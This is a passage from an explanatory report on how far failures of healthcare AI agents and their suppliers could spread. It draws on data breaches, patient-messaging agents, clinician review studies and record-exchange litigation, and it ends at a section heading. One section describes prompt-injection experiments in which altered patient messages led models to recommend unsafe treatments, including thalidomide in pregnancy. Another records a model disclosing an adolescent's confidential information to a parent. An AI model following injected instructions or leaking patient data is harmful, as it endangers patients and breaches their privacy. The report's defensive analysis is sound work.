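The agent's first step is to check a patient's coverage. A breach at TriZetto Provider Solutions, a US company that handles billing for hospitals and clinics, shows that these checks can contain a lot of information, even though they seem the least sensitive step because they don't involve opening the chart.

On 2 October 2025, TriZetto Provider Solutions noticed suspicious activity in a website that its customers use to reach its systems. Its *Notice of Data Breach* says an intruder had been opening records of insurance-eligibility checks since November 2024. Depending on the person, the records included names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, insurance member numbers and other health information, but not bank or payment-card details.

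The company's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 3,433,965 and the start of the breach at 19 November 2024. The intruder therefore had access for 317 days before the company noticed suspicious activity. The filing gives the date of discovery as 28 November 2025, eight weeks later, because that is around when the company learned that the records contained protected health information, according to the HIPAA Journal's *Trizetto Data Breach* (2026). The company began telling its customers on 9 December and wrote to patients on 6 February 2026.

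No AI agent caused this breach, as far as the public record shows. The filing classes it as hacking, and neither the filing nor the company's notice mentions AI. The breach is still evidence of what a thief or a faulty agent could reach with eligibility access, but it can't support conclusions about shared logins because neither document explains how the intruder got in.

The intruder opened historical reports of eligibility checks, according to The HIPAA Journal. An assessor who counts only the patients an agent will look up in future would miss the people in these reports. The records available in such a system, N in the earlier formula, include everyone whose coverage a customer has checked and whose report the supplier still keeps.

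Some patients did not know that the company held information about them. Many of the affected clinics had no contract with it, because their records supplier, OCHIN, had hired it as a subcontractor. One Californian wondered whether the letter was a scam, since it did not name the clinic that had supplied her data. Such chains of suppliers can be much larger, as in the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, another claims processor.

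The long delay also limits how much a cap on speed could have helped. At one person's record every ten seconds, an intruder could still have collected 2.7 million records in 317 days. A cap of 150 records a day would have held the total to 47,550, provided it counted the people in each report rather than the reports. A busy billing company could not work within a cap that low across all its customers, but it could set one for each clinic's login, based on how many patients that clinic sees. Deleting old reports would reduce the number of records an intruder could reach at any speed.

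## An agent that answers patients' messages

A messaging agent starts when a patient writes or calls, whereas a clinician launches the scribe and a clinician's order triggers the prior-authorisation agent. Anyone who can contact the clinic can therefore send text to a model that can open charts, and the same person receives the reply.

Clinics want help answering patients' messages because they receive so many. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that nearly 90 percent of US health systems have a patient portal. Messaging through portals rose by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since.

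### Drafting a reply or sending one

A drafting agent writes a reply for a clinician to edit and send. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes. Most of the early live pilots ran in Epic's inbox, often with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

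An autonomous agent replies to patients without waiting for anyone. Emmie, an assistant in Epic's MyChart portal, can refer to visit notes, laboratory results and past messages, according to Epic. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes a spring 2026 version that also answers general health questions and can put a patient in the queue for a virtual visit. In May 2026, Reid Health became the second US health system to launch Emmie (Reid Health, 2026).

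Amazon Connect Health does similar work by telephone. Since November 2026 it has been able to handle whole calls about appointments, refills and forgotten portal passwords, according to *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). Amazon says the product gives no clinical advice and passes urgent calls to staff. At UC San Diego Health, it saves about a minute a call and 630 staff hours a week, which implies roughly 38,000 calls a week.

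The two kinds of agent need similar information but different powers to act:

| Tool | Drafting agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Reads the patient's earlier messages | The same |
| Chart summary | Reads diagnoses, medications and results | The same |
| Scheduling | Suggests an appointment | Books, moves or cancels one |
| Refill requests | Prepares a request | Submits it |
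| Sending | Puts a draft in the clinician's inbox | Replies by portal, text or telephone |

If the approval step fails, a drafting agent becomes an autonomous one. In the earlier notation, R({approval}) for the drafting agent is close to R(∅) for the autonomous agent, though the autonomous agent may have more tools. An agent can also gain tools after a hospital has assessed it. Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that in October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which let Emmie and Epic's other agents perform tasks in other companies' apps.

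### An outsider writes the input and reads the output

Suppose a group of clinics has 80,000 patients on its portal and receives 600 messages a day. A patient asks whether her kidney test was normal. The agent opens her chart, reads the result and writes back.

A messaging agent can't work under a rule like Muruaga's, which forbids reading private data and then sending something outside, because it must do both to answer the question about the kidney test. The clinics can instead let the agent read only the chart of the patient it is writing to. A patient who tricks the agent into revealing everything it can read then receives only their own chart.

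Attackers also learn faster with a messaging agent, because they see every reply and can adjust the next attempt. An attacker who hides an instruction in a fax to the referral agent may never find out whether it worked.

Patients may soon have AI agents write their messages. Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, warns that health systems will have to either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). A patient's agent could pass on text from a web page that the patient has never read, and it could send hundreds of messages in the time a person takes to type one.

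In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured how often prompt injection changes what a model tells a patient. They simulated 216 conversations covering 12 medical situations. They altered the patient's message in half of the conversations to push the model towards an unsafe treatment, and used the other half as controls. The model recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 altered conversations (94.4 percent) and in four of the 108 controls. The unsafe advice was still there two turns later in 69.4 percent of the altered conversations.

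GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations. These were small, inexpensive models. In October 2025, Lee and colleagues also tried a refined attack on three leading models of the time in one scenario, where a pregnant woman asks about nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the three recommended it in the control runs.

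Newer models have since replaced all six, and the study can't show how well the newer ones would resist injected instructions. Five runs per model is also very few. The models had no tools, so the results cover only bad advice, not disclosed charts or cancelled appointments. They still justify assuming that an injected instruction will sometimes work. Tying reading to sending would not have stopped the dangerous advice to the pregnant woman in the simulation, because she was the right patient and the reply was about her own case.

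### Four boundaries around the agent

The clinics' agent has an account that can open all 80,000 charts. The portal attaches the current patient's identifier to each query. A messaging service checks that the recipient is that patient, and a gateway limits which tools the agent can use. In the drafting version, the EHR holds each reply until a clinician approves it.

| Boundary that fails | Enforced by | Drafting agent | Autonomous agent |
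|---|---|---|---|
| None | | A draft about one patient | A reply to that patient, an appointment or a refill request |
| Link between message and patient | Portal | Drafts based on any of 80,000 charts | Details from any chart can go to whoever wrote |
| Recipient check | Messaging service | An approved reply can go to the wrong person | Any reply can go to the wrong person |
| Tool restriction | Gateway | Anything else its account permits, such as cancelling appointments | The same, without a clinician in the conversation |
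| Approval step | EHR | Drafts go out unread | Has no such step |

#### The right account, the wrong person

The portal can link a message to an account, but it can't verify who typed it. This matters most for adolescents, because US law lets them keep some kinds of care confidential. Portals therefore give parents a separate proxy account that shows less of the record, but many parents use their child's login anyway. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found guardians directly accessed 64 to 76 percent of adolescents' accounts.

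Gabriel Tse and colleagues at Stanford had a language model answer 300 portal messages about patients aged 12 to 17, according to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024). Parents or other proxies had written 213 of the messages, and the model recognised 76 percent of those as proxy-written. Two of its replies gave a caregiver confidential information that the caregiver had not asked for.

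Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere between about one reply in 1,200 and one in 40. A clinic that sent 1,000 such replies a month might disclose an adolescent's secrets about once in that time, or more than 20 times. Every boundary in the table would hold each time, because the account, the chart and the recipient would all match.

A better model might recognise more parents, but the clinics would still be relying on a guess about who wrote each message. Removing confidential entries from what the agent can read about anyone aged 12 to 17 would be safer. A teenager asking about contraception would then have to wait for a clinician, which is a serious drawback because the question may be urgent and the teenager may not ask again.

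On the telephone, the agent itself has to match the caller to a patient record. Pennic (2026) explains in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that callers verify their identity once against the EHR and can then move between tasks. One mistaken match would therefore open all of those tasks to the wrong person. The password reset is the most serious, because it could give an impostor access to the patient's portal account long after the call ended. If the check relied on names, birth dates and insurance numbers, records like those in the TriZetto breach would be enough to pass it.

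Callers can also resume an unfinished task in a later call without repeating themselves. An assessor should ask how the agent identifies a returning caller. If a phone number is enough, anyone in the household could continue the patient's task.

#### The recipient check

In a portal, the software can use the same patient identifier to select both the chart and the recipient. If it mislabels Anna's message as Beth's, the agent opens Beth's chart and replies to Beth, who learns nothing about Anna's chart. If the software looks up the recipient separately, the same mistake sends Beth's details to Anna. Two boundaries that depend on one component usually make an assessment worse, but here the shared identifier keeps the chart and the recipient matched. Beth could still see Anna's information if the reply repeats something from Anna's message.

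Text messages are riskier because the phone number in the patient's file may now belong to a former partner or a stranger, and the check confirms only that the number matches the file. The model should never supply the number itself.

#### The tool restriction

Tools that look harmless separately can break a boundary when combined. Suppose the agent can update contact details and request password resets. An impostor who passes the identity check gives a new email address, the agent saves it, and the reset link then goes to the address on file, as the rules require. The clinics could prevent this by sending a notice to the old address and refusing resets for a day after any change.

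If the scheduling tool can cancel anyone's appointment, the agent could harm patients outside the conversation. Like the assistant in the Australian gym case, it could take away someone else's place, perhaps that of a patient waiting for a biopsy. The EHR should accept a cancellation only for the patient in the current conversation, so that the rule still holds if the gateway fails.

### Can a clinician's approval stop a bad reply?

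Hospitals usually present approval as the main safeguard on drafting agents. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, points out that such a safeguard works only if the review happens and the reviewer can spot the error.

Biro and colleagues tested this with messages in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in one hospital system around Baltimore and Washington, according to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor reviewed AI drafts replying to 18 invented patient messages and could edit them before "sending". Four drafts contained planted errors:

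- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

Medical Economics reports that seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft edited it but left the error in. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts.

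With only 20 doctors, the percentages are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could be about 40 to 85 percent. The doctors also weren't answering real patients, and nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty. Biro and colleagues suggest that reliable drafts make reviewers less watchful, so when errors are rare, doctors might miss an even larger share of them. None of the planted errors involved another patient's data, so the study didn't test whether doctors would notice a stranger's test result in a reply.

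Clinicians may send drafts untouched less often in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4 percent of drafts. But an edit doesn't prove that the clinician checked the facts, since some doctors edited drafts and left the planted errors in.

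*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives a clearer picture of why reviewers fail. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers did not test how well the radiologists did without suggestions.

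This suggests that the approval step is not fully independent of the agent, because a persuasive but wrong draft may mislead the clinician meant to stop it. The clinics could reduce this effect by showing the patient's message and the relevant chart entries first, and the draft only when the clinician asks for it.

Requiring a clinician to approve each draft also limits how fast messages go out, even if the clinician catches no errors. At 30 seconds per draft, a clinician can send only 60 in half an hour. A button that approves a whole page of drafts at once would remove that limit.

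Requiring approval for drafts doesn't limit what the agent reads. The New York system generated drafts for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply. If each draft also draws on the patient's chart, most of that reading helps nobody. Drafting only when a clinician asks would reduce the number of charts at risk if a network boundary failed.

A statement that someone approved a message does not prove that they did. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reproduces an early draft from Epic's system that ends with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message. That line was in the draft before the review. To check whether the review happened, an investigator would need the EHR's log of when the clinician opened the draft and what they changed.

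### Thirty minutes, 1,800 patients

Suppose the clinics let the agent send messages by itself. It starts texting 5,000 patients their blood test results, but a faulty update has shifted the list by one line, so each patient receives the next patient's name and result. The agent sends one message a second, so by the time staff stop it after 30 minutes, 1,800 patients have received someone else's result.

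A cap of 100 messages an hour reduces this to 50, provided the messaging service spaces them evenly. Other versions of the same cap let more through:

| Limit in the messaging service | Patients reached in 30 minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 |
| 100 per clock hour | Up to 200 |
| 100 in any 60 minutes | 100 |
| One every 36 seconds | 50 |

Like the calendar-day cap on authorisation requests, a clock-hour cap lets a second batch through when the count resets. Spacing replies evenly avoids this and delays ordinary patients' replies only slightly. The clinics receive an average of 75 messages an hour over an eight-hour day, and if 20 arrive together, the last reply goes out within 12 minutes.

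The figure of 50 also assumes that the clinics notice the fault as quickly with the cap as without it. Suppose the first complaint comes only after 600 patients have received a message, and staff then need 20 minutes to stop the agent. Without a cap, the complaint arrives after ten minutes and the total is 1,800. With the cap and evenly spaced messages, it takes six hours to reach 600 patients, and another 33 receive a message while staff respond. The total is then 633, nearly 13 times the original estimate of 50.

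To get the full benefit, the clinics need an alert that doesn't depend on patients to report errors. A program could compare the name in each message with the recipient's name and stop the run at the first mismatch. Staff could also check the first 20 messages before releasing the rest. This staff check would suit a large mailing better than the cap, under which 5,000 messages would take 50 hours.

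Errors in conversation are harder to detect because no clinician sees the reply. TechTarget reports that Epic doesn't let care teams read patients' conversations with Emmie. This restriction is reasonable because patients may ask a chatbot about symptoms that embarrass them, but it means someone else has to look for mistakes.

*Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an Epic assistant that explained test results to patients at UC San Diego Health. The 131 patients who completed a survey mostly liked it, but apart from some initial checks, the researchers neither logged its answers nor systematically reviewed them for errors. Epic has since begun testing the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations, which an automated grader scores and people periodically audit. These tests can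 find bad explanations before patients see them, but they would not reveal that a live messaging service had started sending results to the wrong people.

### Why a sent message cannot be recalled

A clinic cannot control a text message once it reaches a phone. The clinic may be able to remove a message from its own portal, but the patient may already have read it, saved a picture of it or shown it to a relative. After a telephone call, there is nothing to remove. The Ontario hospital could only ask the recipients to delete the email.

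Patients may also act on a message before a correction arrives. Someone wrongly told that their potassium is normal may keep taking a drug that is raising it. The clinics can send a second message, but they can't be sure the patient will open it, and a patient who gets two contradictory messages may not know which to believe. Staff would have to telephone anyone in danger. At five minutes a call, calling 1,800 patients would take 150 hours, compared with about four hours for 50.

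The clinics can hold each message for 30 minutes before sending it, so that they have time to recall it. Patients who normally wait hours for a reply would hardly notice. The delay helps only if a person or a program checks the waiting messages, because complaints would also come 30 minutes later. Whoever stops the agent must also empty the queue, or the messaging service could keep delivering the agent's messages for half an hour after the agent has stopped. OpenAI advises companies to verify that a shutdown has also contained work the agent had already handed on.

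## Suppliers that hold access for many hospitals

The agents discussed so far each work for one organisation, so a failure could expose only that organisation's charts. Many hospitals instead buy an agent from a supplier that runs it for dozens of customers. Even if a hospital carefully restricts its own agent, a fault in something the supplier shares between customers could expose its patients' data.

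Suppose a supplier runs the prior-authorisation agent for 40 hospitals with 300,000 charts each, or 12 million in total. Each hospital is a tenant and has issued the supplier a token that works only on its own EHR. A hospital that maps only its own deployment will find that the agent can reach at most 300,000 charts, so the supplier has to map all 40 deployments.

### What the hospitals share

The strongest way to separate the hospitals is to give each one its own database, credentials and running copy of the software. This is expensive because the supplier must maintain 40 of each. A cheaper design keeps all the hospitals' data in one database, labels every row with a hospital's identifier, and filters every query by that identifier. If a programmer forgets the filter in one query, the database returns rows from all 40 hospitals.

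| Shared component | What keeps the hospitals apart | What opens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Database of requests | Hospital identifier on each query | Requests and attachments stored for 40 hospitals |
| Token store | Permission check on the store | 12 million charts, through 40 EHRs |
| Search index | Hospital filter on each search | Passages from any hospital's documents |
| Logs | Often nothing | Chart extracts that the agent has handled |
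| Support console | Staff login and the customer's consent | Whatever support staff can view for any customer |
| Model provider's account | The supplier's own labels, if any | Prompts that the provider still keeps |

The token store is the most dangerous of these components. The agent works at all hours, so the supplier must keep long-lived credentials for every hospital. The other components hold copies of data the agent has already used, but a thief with the tokens can fetch charts the agent has never opened.

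Stealing from 40 hospitals also takes no longer than stealing from one. At ten charts a second, a thief needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to copy 300,000 charts from one EHR. The thief can copy from the other 39 EHRs at the same time, so copying all 12 million charts takes no longer. If each hospital's EHR allowed the agent 150 charts in any 24 hours, the thief would get 6,000 on the first day.

The supplier could encrypt each hospital's tokens with a different key, so that someone who copied only the token store couldn't use them. But if one program serves every hospital, it must be able to use all 40 keys, and so could anyone who took control of it. Running a separate copy for each hospital solves this only if no single administrator's login controls all the copies. Otherwise, a compromise of that login would be a common-cause failure that exposes every hospital.

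A search index can leak data even when no one is trying to steal it. Agents often use one to find passages close in meaning to a question. If the filter that limits results to one hospital fails while the agent is gathering evidence about a patient's back pain, the index may return a passage about someone with similar back pain at another hospital. The similarity also makes the mistake harder for the nurse to notice.

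Logs tend to contain patient data because engineers record what the agent read and wrote so that they can investigate errors. Engineers also search logs across customers to see how far a fault has spread, which is harder when each hospital's logs are separate. The supplier could record only identifiers and error codes by default, though some faults would then take longer to diagnose.

Support staff may need to see a customer's screen to solve a problem. If 25 engineers can open any hospital's account at any time, a thief who steals one engineer's password can open them all. The supplier can instead limit engineers to accounts where the hospital has granted them access, for an hour at a time, with an emergency procedure for nights.

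The company that hosts the language model is usually a subcontractor of the supplier. It doesn't need an EHR token, so a failure there exposes only the data that the supplier has sent and the host has kept. If 40 hospitals each generate 60 requests a day, a host that keeps prompts for 30 days would hold extracts from 72,000 requests, while one that deletes each prompt after answering would hold almost none.

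OpenAI divides responsibility similarly for agents that a provider operates. The provider is responsible for separating tenants and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer still has to decide what access to grant and check that the limits work.

### An open database at Serviceaide

Serviceaide, a Californian company, provided IT support management to Catholic Health, a non-profit hospital system in Buffalo, New York. According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), patient information in a Catholic Health database was publicly available for 47 days, from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The information covered 483,126 patients. The HIPAA Journal reports that anyone could read it without logging in, so the boundary that failed was the login check.

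The database ran on Elasticsearch, software for searching large collections of data. Depending on the patient, it held Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, treatment details, and email addresses or usernames with passwords. An assessor looking for patient data might easily have skipped an IT support supplier.

Serviceaide learned of the exposure on 15 November, ten days after it had ended, and does not explain what ended it. The company found no evidence that anyone had copied the data but could not rule it out. A blast-radius table would list 483,126 records as exposed and the number taken as unknown.

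An outside firm took until 20 March 2025 to work out whose information was in the database. Serviceaide dated its letters to patients 9 May, 175 days after it learned of the problem. A supplier that already knows which patients' data each of its databases holds can avoid most of that delay.

Serviceaide describes the database as Catholic Health's and mentions no other customer. If each customer had its own database, this may have limited the damage to one hospital system.

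The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, reprints Serviceaide's (2025) website notice under a headline that implicates an "AI platform", but neither the notice nor the letter mentions AI. An unsecured database would explain everything Serviceaide has described, so the case is poor evidence about agents, though it shows what can leak from an exposed search index.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

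Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other systems. Many of the tokens gave access to accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support cases.

Google's threat-intelligence team reported that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

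Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to find out how the thieves got the tokens. According to Salesloft, the thieves had access to its GitHub account, which held source code, from March to June. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. The boundaries around those tokens had failed, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce or any customer's password.

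The damage went beyond the first set of accounts because customers had pasted passwords and keys into support cases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data. The thieves also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. A customer that thought of Drift only as a Salesforce add-on would have missed that route.

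Okta, a Drift customer that sells login software, reported that someone tried to use its stolen Drift token and failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. A hospital can put the same restriction on a supplier's token. This won't stop a thief who works from inside the supplier's network, and the hospital has to update the list of approved addresses whenever the supplier's addresses change.

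The thieves used the Drift agent's tokens directly, and its language model played no known part in the theft. They had no need for a prompt injection, and a better-behaved model would have made no difference. Still, the tokens existed because companies had connected an agent to their records. This makes Drift the closest of the three incidents to what could happen with a hospital's agent, even though the stolen data was mostly business records.

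### One login at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen credentials on 12 February that year to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. He said they moved through the company's systems, copied data, and on 21 February released ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner can't use them.

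At Change Healthcare, the boundary that failed was the login to one portal, and the criminals had access for nine days. The company raised its estimate of the people affected from 100 million in October 2024 to 190 million in January 2025, and then to about 192.7 million that July, 56 times as many as in the TriZetto breach. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but a victim can't verify that thieves have deleted every copy of the data.

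Change Healthcare disconnected its systems to stop the attack from spreading, and hospitals could no longer send claims through it. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, and 74 percent reported an effect on patient care and 94 percent reported a financial effect.

Healthcare providers are suing over both the attack and the shutdown, according to the *Transfer Order* (2026) from the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups similar US federal lawsuits. In December 2025, the judge handling the lawsuits dismissed some of the patients' and providers' claims and let others proceed, according to a letter from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

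No public account attributes any role in the attack to an AI agent. The case shows assessors a harm that a count of charts leaves out, because cutting off a shared supplier protects data but also stops the supplier's work for every customer at once. A hospital that depends on one agent for all its authorisation requests therefore needs a second way to send them, and its staff need some practice using it.

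### Joining a national record exchange

A supplier that joins a national record exchange can also reach the records of hospitals that have never hired it. The two large US frameworks for this are Carequality, which private organisations created, and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which Congress created.

Suppose a clinic in Florida is treating a visitor from Ohio. The clinic's software sends the visitor's name and date of birth through the exchange and states that the purpose is treatment. If a hospital in Ohio finds a match, it returns the records, usually without anyone there reviewing the request. The doctor may learn of a dangerous allergy within seconds.

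The requester supplies the purpose, and the Ohio hospital can't verify it. The hospital can check that the request came through a recognised member, but not whether there is a patient in the Florida clinic. An agent with a supplier's exchange connection could put "treatment" on every request, just as it could type a plausible reason to override a locked chart. It could then reach records at other member hospitals for anyone it can identify, in addition to the 12 million charts held by the supplier's customers.

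The main check comes earlier, when an organisation joins. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) in the Health Gorilla cases explains that companies called implementers connect new members, and that contracts bind both. Epic and Health Gorilla, two competing implementers, are now in court over how well that check worked.

#### Epic's case and Health Gorilla's answer

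Epic, OCHIN (a records supplier) and three health systems sued Health Gorilla and several of its customers on 13 January 2026. The customers allegedly obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by claiming to treat the patients, then marketed the records to personal-injury lawyers, according to *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, a case summary by the Sequoia Project, a non-profit that works on record exchange. Epic also alleges that the customers hid behind shell companies and fictitious websites.

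According to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, Epic alleges that RavillaMed, a defendant that advertises care for chronic illness, took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending far fewer back. Epic argues that a practice really treating those patients would have produced more records of its own, and that Health Gorilla ignored such signs.

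Health Gorilla (2026) denied wrongdoing in a statement on 27 January, two weeks after Epic sued, and its chief executive called Epic's allegations "unfounded and wholly misleading". The company says it suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of the allegations and began an investigation. In February, it asked the court to dismiss the case, which it calls a governance dispute that belonged in the networks' contractual processes (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*). It also accuses Epic of using the lawsuit to deter competitors.

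One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has settled. It admitted that its business had been requesting and summarising records and passing them to law firms, and that the care it had meant to provide "did not happen". It also said it believed Health Gorilla knew this. Health Gorilla replies that GuardDog never claims to have told it, and that GuardDog described its services as treatment in 21 recorded meetings. In a later joint statement with Health Gorilla, a co-owner of GuardDog said the services had been for treatment, which is hard to reconcile with the admission.

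On Epic's account, Health Gorilla failed to vet its customers. Health Gorilla's account implies that a customer can pass the vetting by giving a consistent but false description of its business. Either way, the hospitals that released the records had no effective way of their own to check what the records would be used for.

A single hospital would also struggle to spot the pattern. If RavillaMed's 17,000 records had come evenly from 100 hospitals, each would have released 170 that month, or fewer than six a day. An implementer, or an EHR supplier such as Epic, can add up requests across many hospitals and compare them with what the requester sends back.

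#### Where the case stands

A permanent injunction now bars GuardDog from requesting records through Carequality and requires it to delete those it obtained (Bloomberg Law, *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access*, 2026). In June, Epic dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them (Olsen, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, 2026). If that's true, investigators can't assume that the member named on a request is the one that made it.

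Patients have brought their own lawsuits. On 7 August 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation grouped nine proposed class actions before one judge in southern Florida and said it intended to add Epic's case, subject to objections. Some patients are suing Epic and hospitals as well as Health Gorilla, alleging that they failed to protect the records. Trinity Health and Reid Health, which are suing over the disclosures in one case, are therefore defendants in others. The Sequoia Project's summary lists Epic's case as pending and also records the GuardDog injunction and the dismissal of the claims against SelfRx.

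The government has meanwhile tightened its supervision of TEFCA. In June 2026 the federal health-technology office awarded a new contract to oversee the exchange's rules, according to *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026).

### What a hospital should ask a supplier to show

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026) covers a purchase from the first proposal to the end of the contract. It recommends asking the supplier for an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, outside services and other components in a product and shows which AI features are switched on. The supplier should also show that it has a privacy agreement with every subcontractor that handles patient data.

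Several of the Council's suggested contract terms bear directly on reach:

- The supplier reports security incidents within a fixed time, such as 24 to 48 hours.
- The hospital may audit security controls, and may approve or reject particular subcontractors.
- The supplier gives notice of updates, for example 30 days for routine ones and 72 hours for security patches, and the hospital may delay or refuse them.
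- The supplier returns or destroys the hospital's data when the contract ends, and certifies the destruction.

A supplier can't easily honour a hospital's right to refuse an update when 40 hospitals share one running copy of the software. It could release each update to one hospital's test system first, and then to a few hospitals at a time. A faulty release that removed the patient filter might then affect two hospitals instead of 40.

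When a contract ends, the hospital should also revoke the supplier's tokens in its own EHR. Destroying the data doesn't revoke them, and a forgotten token can still work after the contract ends, just as the Ontario invitation still worked after a job had ended.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI products into four levels by how much their failure could harm patients, finances or operations, and lists meeting-scheduling assistants among its low-impact examples. That rating is reasonable if the failure is a wrong suggestion, but Drift was only a sales chat agent, and its tokens gave access to hundreds of companies' records. The Council also asks hospitals to classify products by the sensitivity of their data. For a blast-radius assessment, the hospital should set the level by what the product's credentials can access, even if its task is trivial.

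The Council warns that AI features often arrive in products a hospital already owns, through an update that triggers no review. The questions below are therefore worth asking existing suppliers too. They make the Council's broad headings specific enough for a hospital to enter the answers in its own table.

| What the hospital needs to know | What the supplier can show |
|---|---|
| Can another customer's agent reach our data? | A test with two invented hospitals and the tenant filter switched off |
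| What would a thief get from the token store? | The scopes and lifetime of our token, and how many customers share the store |
| How fast can you cut off access? | A timed drill, which we check against our own EHR's log |
| Which of your staff can see our charts? | The number of people, who approves each session, and a log of past sessions |
| Who else receives our data? | The bill of materials, with how long each company keeps what it receives |
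| Can you request records from an exchange? | The purposes you may state, and who checks them |

A small hospital may have little power to make suppliers answer. The Council suggests a short set of baseline questions for these hospitals, and notes that some suppliers offer one-sided terms or refuse to sign a hospital's privacy agreement. The second and third questions in the table are probably the best to keep, because the token store determines the worst possible damage and the cut-off time determines how much of that damage occurs.

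### When the supplier says that answering is a risk

A supplier may object, with some reason, that a full description of its architecture would help an attacker. If 40 hospitals each receive a diagram showing where the token store is and which accounts can open it, a thief can steal it from whichever hospital protects it worst. The Salesloft thieves had access to source code months before they used the tokens. Suppliers also have trade secrets, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that contracts protect those of both parties.

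Secrecy is a poor boundary, however, because designs leak. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even when an opponent knows everything except the key. In the Salesloft theft, the thieves had the company's source code even though its customers did not. If a supplier's safety depends on nobody knowing the layout, a hospital has reason to doubt the supplier's other boundaries.

The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by asking about the consequences of a failure instead of the system's design. It needs to know, for example, that one fault could expose the tokens of 40 customers, that its own token can read 300,000 charts, and that revoking the token takes ten minutes. An attacker would learn little from these facts beyond the supplier's size. The hospital doesn't need server names, software versions or network addresses.

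The supplier could let an independent assessor inspect the full design and report the results to every customer. The hospitals could share the cost, which would help small hospitals most. The hospitals should agree on the assessor's questions themselves, since an assessor whom the supplier hires and instructs may confirm that each control works without asking what happens when it fails. OpenAI suggests asking outside suppliers for threat models and past security audits before connecting an agent to them. A supplier could also show a hospital's engineer the sensitive parts of the design on screen without handing over copies.

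The hospital can trust the supplier less if it enforces limits in its own systems, as Okta did. Narrow scopes, a daily cap on charts and a list of approved addresses keep working when the supplier's token store fails. If the supplier still won't say how it separates its customers, the assessor should write "unknown" in that row and assume a thief could do everything the hospital's token allows.

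## The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 2026

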